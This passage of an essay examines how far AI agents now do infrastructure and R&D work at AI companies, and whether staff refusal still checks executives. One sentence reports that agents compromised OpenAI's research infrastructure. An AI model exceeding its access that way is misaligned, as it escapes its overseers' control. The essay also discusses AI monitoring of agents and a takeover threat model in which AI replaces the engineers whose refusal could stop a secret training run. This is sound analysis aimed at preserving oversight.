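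These models are no longer the best available, and Shen and colleagues note that nobody has tested agents on installing a complete training or serving system. But an agent repairing a cluster has the same difficulty choosing a test that shows whether the work is done. The Azure user's reboot would have passed a quick check, because the error returned only when training resumed. *InfraBench* (2026) likewise warns that a repair may work once and then fail under load or after a restart.

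### Why repair is harder to automate than kernel tuning

A wrong repair affects a live system, whereas a bad kernel candidate wastes a few minutes on one GPU before the search discards it. For example, unnecessarily restarting a job on 16,384 GPUs wastes about 5,500 GPU-hours if 20 minutes of work are lost.

Suppose a correct repair saves B hours of waiting for an engineer, a wrong one loses C hours, and the agent is right with probability p. Acting without approval pays off on average if

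p > C / (B + C)

With an hour to save, the required success rate depends heavily on the action. The losses here are illustrative:

| Action | Lost if wrong | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart one process | 5 minutes | 8% |
| Restart the whole job | 20 minutes | 25% |
| Change storage settings, at the risk of damaging checkpoints | 24 hours | 96% |

TSGuard was right 86% of the time on its test set. An agent with that accuracy could safely restart jobs but should not change storage settings, which supports Microsoft's use of a fixed list of actions.

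Faults are also too rare for the trial and error that works on kernels. It takes about 430 faults per agent to reliably distinguish an agent that repairs 95% of faults from one that repairs 90%. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, so its cluster would take more than seven years to produce enough faults for both agents. Meta's would take about four months, but its faults were of many different kinds. In the Azure data, each distinct GPU fault occurred almost nine times in a year on average, while faults in AI frameworks hardly ever recurred. Agents can therefore learn routine hardware repairs from experience much more easily than software repairs.

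Even judging the result of an action can be difficult. *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (Vashishtha, 2026) describes a firmware update that stopped automatically because too many machines had failed to reboot cleanly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, so it had not caused the failures. An agent that looked only at failures after the update might have reversed it unnecessarily. Vashishtha's team changed the check to exclude machines that were already unhealthy and then finished the update.

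A small test cluster reduces the danger but can't reproduce every fault. A storage bottleneck in Lablup's cluster appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four. Five organizations, including the storage supplier and NVIDIA's Korean branch, had to combine their measurements to find the cause. An agent with access to only one organization's systems would have lacked much of the evidence.

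## How much of this work AI companies have handed over

Outsiders can test an agent on a kernel or a broken cluster, but only an AI company can measure how much of its own engineering is done by agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both published such figures in 2026, though most cover AI research and development as a whole and only a few are specific to infrastructure.

### Tasks completed at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined the tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. It counted people who build research infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have taken. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. This may overstate the agents' success rate, because vague tasks are harder to judge and may also fail more often.

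A second *Research acceleration* report followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

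The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model for users. Monitoring mostly involves comparing measurements with normal values. Code for a serving engine has to work with many models and settings, and unit tests often miss its faults, as *RealisticTritonBench* showed.

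The low success rate on inference code, 25%, is the most direct evidence of how far a leading company can leave its serving software to agents. Even when an agent failed, it may have done most of the work before somebody corrected it, but the company still needed a person who could recognize the mistake.

Agents do better at troubleshooting. OpenAI's staff say the agents are excellent at fixing problems with internal research infrastructure, and requests for help in one of the main support channels have fallen. Attendance also dropped in 2026 at office hours that several teams held for researchers with failing experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other improvements. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These declines don't show how often the agents' fixes were right, but researchers would probably have returned to the office hours if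 many had failed.

#### The effect of changing what people delegate

The mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Suppose they delegate only monitoring and inference code, and agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for coding. If monitoring grows from 30% to 70% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 41% to 63%, even though the agents are no better.

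The rates could also understate how much the agents have improved. According to the September report, researchers increasingly delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which may be harder. Comparing tasks of similar length removes some of this effect, but two tasks that each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Giving the March and October models the same tasks would separate improvement in the agents from changes in the tasks.

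OpenAI also measures how long agents run. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent workdays of eight hours each for every day of human labor. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

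In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. By this rough estimate, the gain is large but far smaller than the agents' running time might suggest.

### Code and tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

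Anthropic writes that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. Shorter code can also be better. Magellan's short inlining rule beat LLVM's much longer one, but it would count as very little work if measured by lines of code.

In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) shows that the same eightfold increase fits two very different situations. In one, AI has made coding at least 23 times as fast, but additional code is worth little, so researchers spend their time on other bottlenecks. In the other, the speedup is much smaller, but researchers write much more code because it is still valuable. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but the ambiguity is a good reason not to estimate progress from lines of code.

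Anthropic also asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up the staff's work about fivefold would be enough.

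#### Infrastructure work

In one of Anthropic's infrastructure examples, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash after a routine upgrade. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the incident. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while Anthropic says such work normally takes two or three days. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years.

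The company selected these successes, so they show what agents can do when things go well. Anthropic's classification of Claude Code sessions gives an average success rate. In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, as judged by another Claude model.

Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code is, so 52x is a poor guide to the speedup possible on a real training run, but the comparison with earlier models and with a person is fair.

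Anthropic's engineers now have more code than they can review. An automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before the company merges them. Anthropic tested the reviewer on the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents and found that it would have caught roughly a third of them.

#### Who leads each task

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses levels of automation proposed by the research group Epoch AI, ranging from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, "AI-led," Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

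IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To measure this, Anthropic grouped about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of Claude's involvement. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with Claude, and none of it was fully autonomous.

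Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% measure different things. Anthropic's index includes work that people never gave to an agent, weighted by the time people would spend on it. OpenAI's figure covers only delegated tasks of a certain length, so a company could have a high success rate on those tasks and still delegate little.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Agents could do much of a company's work without making its models improve any faster, for example if the company spent the time saved on less useful projects. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure how much faster the models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR interviewed around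 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
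| Other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, with 1.3x or 3x also believable |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

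METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but is very unsure of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. The estimate covers all of Anthropic's research and engineering, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of faster kernels or better clusters. It is also limited to well-specified tasks, on which AI models tend to do best.

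Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still say what kind of evidence was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it. It says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

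The redactions matter because Anthropic's public account was less alarming than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher factor plausible. METR calculated from those private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

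### What people still do

None of these sources describes a company in which agents do the whole job. People still have four main tasks:

- They choose the goals. OpenAI's staff set research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. Anthropic finds that Claude performs much worse than people at choosing what to work on, in engineering as well as research.
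- They write the evaluators. In an Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment themselves, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rules.
- They judge results. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticized agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop."
- They approve deployment. When Claude repairs and tests a broken pipeline at Anthropic, it asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix. People at OpenAI decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. In July, after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments.

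Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step and asked models what they would do instead. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed a better step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports early results from a test called InnovationEval, which suggest that AI cannot yet do so. This fits the companies' own measurements and suggests that the tasks people still do are essential, even if they take up a small part of the day.

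### Staff cooperation as a check on power

These tasks also give employees some influence over the people who control a company. An executive who wanted to secretly train a model that obeyed one person would need engineers to prepare the cluster, start the training and keep it going. Those engineers could refuse, resign or tell somebody outside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for such human support, which could let a very small group seize power.

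Infrastructure engineers are a good test of this argument because they are scarce, and a company can't train or serve a large model without their work. If agents can do that work, the company's leaders have less to lose when engineers refuse to do it. Engineers who know this may also be less willing to risk their jobs by refusing.

#### How few engineers would suffice

Refusal stops the work when the people who remain are too few to do it:

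share of staff who must refuse > 1 − (people needed / people employed)

As AI makes each person more productive, fewer people are needed for the same work. For a team of 100 that was fully occupied before it had agents, the estimates above would mean:

| Output per person with agents | Source of the estimate | People needed | Refusals that would stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | OpenAI's survey on headcount | 60 | 41 |
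| 4x | Anthropic's poll of employees | 25 | 76 |
| 10x | Anthropic's expectation for companies that use today's models | 10 | 91 |

The table treats engineers as interchangeable, but if one person is the only expert on a component, that person's refusal may matter more than forty others'. The productivity figures come from research staff in general, and agents' low success rate on inference code suggests that the gain is smaller for that work. However, a company in a dispute with its staff could postpone new features and do only essential work, since serving an existing model takes fewer people than developing the next one.

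The Bun translation is the best evidence so far that one engineer can direct a very large amount of agent work, but Bun was an unusually favorable case. No company has reported running a frontier training cluster with a few people.

#### How quickly a company could replace them

Hardware fails so often in a large cluster that a training run without repairs would stop on the first day. Automatic restarts and agents can now handle many familiar faults, so a run at a company with good automation would probably continue without human operators until an unfamiliar fault occurred. In one test, TSGuard failed to diagnose 28 Azure incidents, which had taken experienced engineers a median of 123 hours.

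Even skilled engineers need time to learn a new company's systems. Agents can start at once, but they need the same knowledge. Much of it is in incident records, code comments and guides that engineers write for agents. The better this material is, the easier it is to replace the people who wrote it. OpenAI's office hours are poorly attended, which suggests that agents can already find much of the everyday knowledge without asking a person.

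Employees may also lose some of their understanding of the systems they supervise. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." An employee in that position would have less knowledge to withhold in a dispute and might not notice a suspicious change. Another wrote that asking colleagues for small favors used to create "a little mutual awareness," which asking Claude does not. Staff who rarely work together may find it harder to organize a joint refusal, though this is speculation.

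#### Who would notice

Employees can only refuse to take part in something they know about. An engineer tuning a kernel sees matrix sizes and number formats, which reveal almost nothing about what the model will do. The people who schedule and monitor computing jobs are more likely to notice a secret training run, because it would occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. But OpenAI's agents succeed most often at monitoring training runs. A company could therefore automate the work that makes a secret run visible before it automates the work of building its serving software.

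At Anthropic, other AI systems monitor the agents. In August they checked more than a billion agent decisions before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. This is a sensible way to find rare problems in so much activity, but whoever decides what counts as high priority has a lot of influence.

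A human approval step can preserve some of the check on executives. If two engineers from separate teams have to approve every large training run, an executive needs their consent even when agents do all the work. This protects against misuse only if the executive can't remove the requirement or appoint the approvers. Agents could also refuse improper orders. The people who control their training could try to change that, so it is safest for someone outside that group to test the agents.

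#### Dependence on other organizations

A company that no longer needs many engineers still depends on other organizations. Most AI companies buy accelerators from NVIDIA or rent them from a cloud provider, and they need replacement parts, drivers and firmware. Doing without outside help can also be difficult when something goes wrong. For example, five organizations had to combine their measurements to find the cause of Lablup's storage bottleneck. A chip maker or cloud provider could therefore put pressure on an AI company even if all its employees obeyed its leaders.

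This check works only if the supplier wants to use it. A supplier has a commercial interest in keeping a large customer and may know even less than the customer's staff about what the chips are doing. A company can also reduce its dependence on suppliers. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, so it could move some of its work if one supplier withdrew. Google designs its own TPUs and develops the XLA compiler and the Borg scheduler, so fewer outsiders could interrupt its work.

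Open-source maintainers have less power to withhold their work. A company that already has a copy of PyTorch, Triton or vLLM can keep using it under the existing license even if every maintainer objects. If the maintainers refused to accept its changes or help with its problems, the company would have to maintain a private version. That version could work for a long time with the same models and chips, but a new generation of accelerators would make it much harder to maintain, because the company would have to adapt the compiler, framework and kernels without the projects that now share this work. Agents already write much of the code involved, but they have not yet shown that they can keep such a version working for years.
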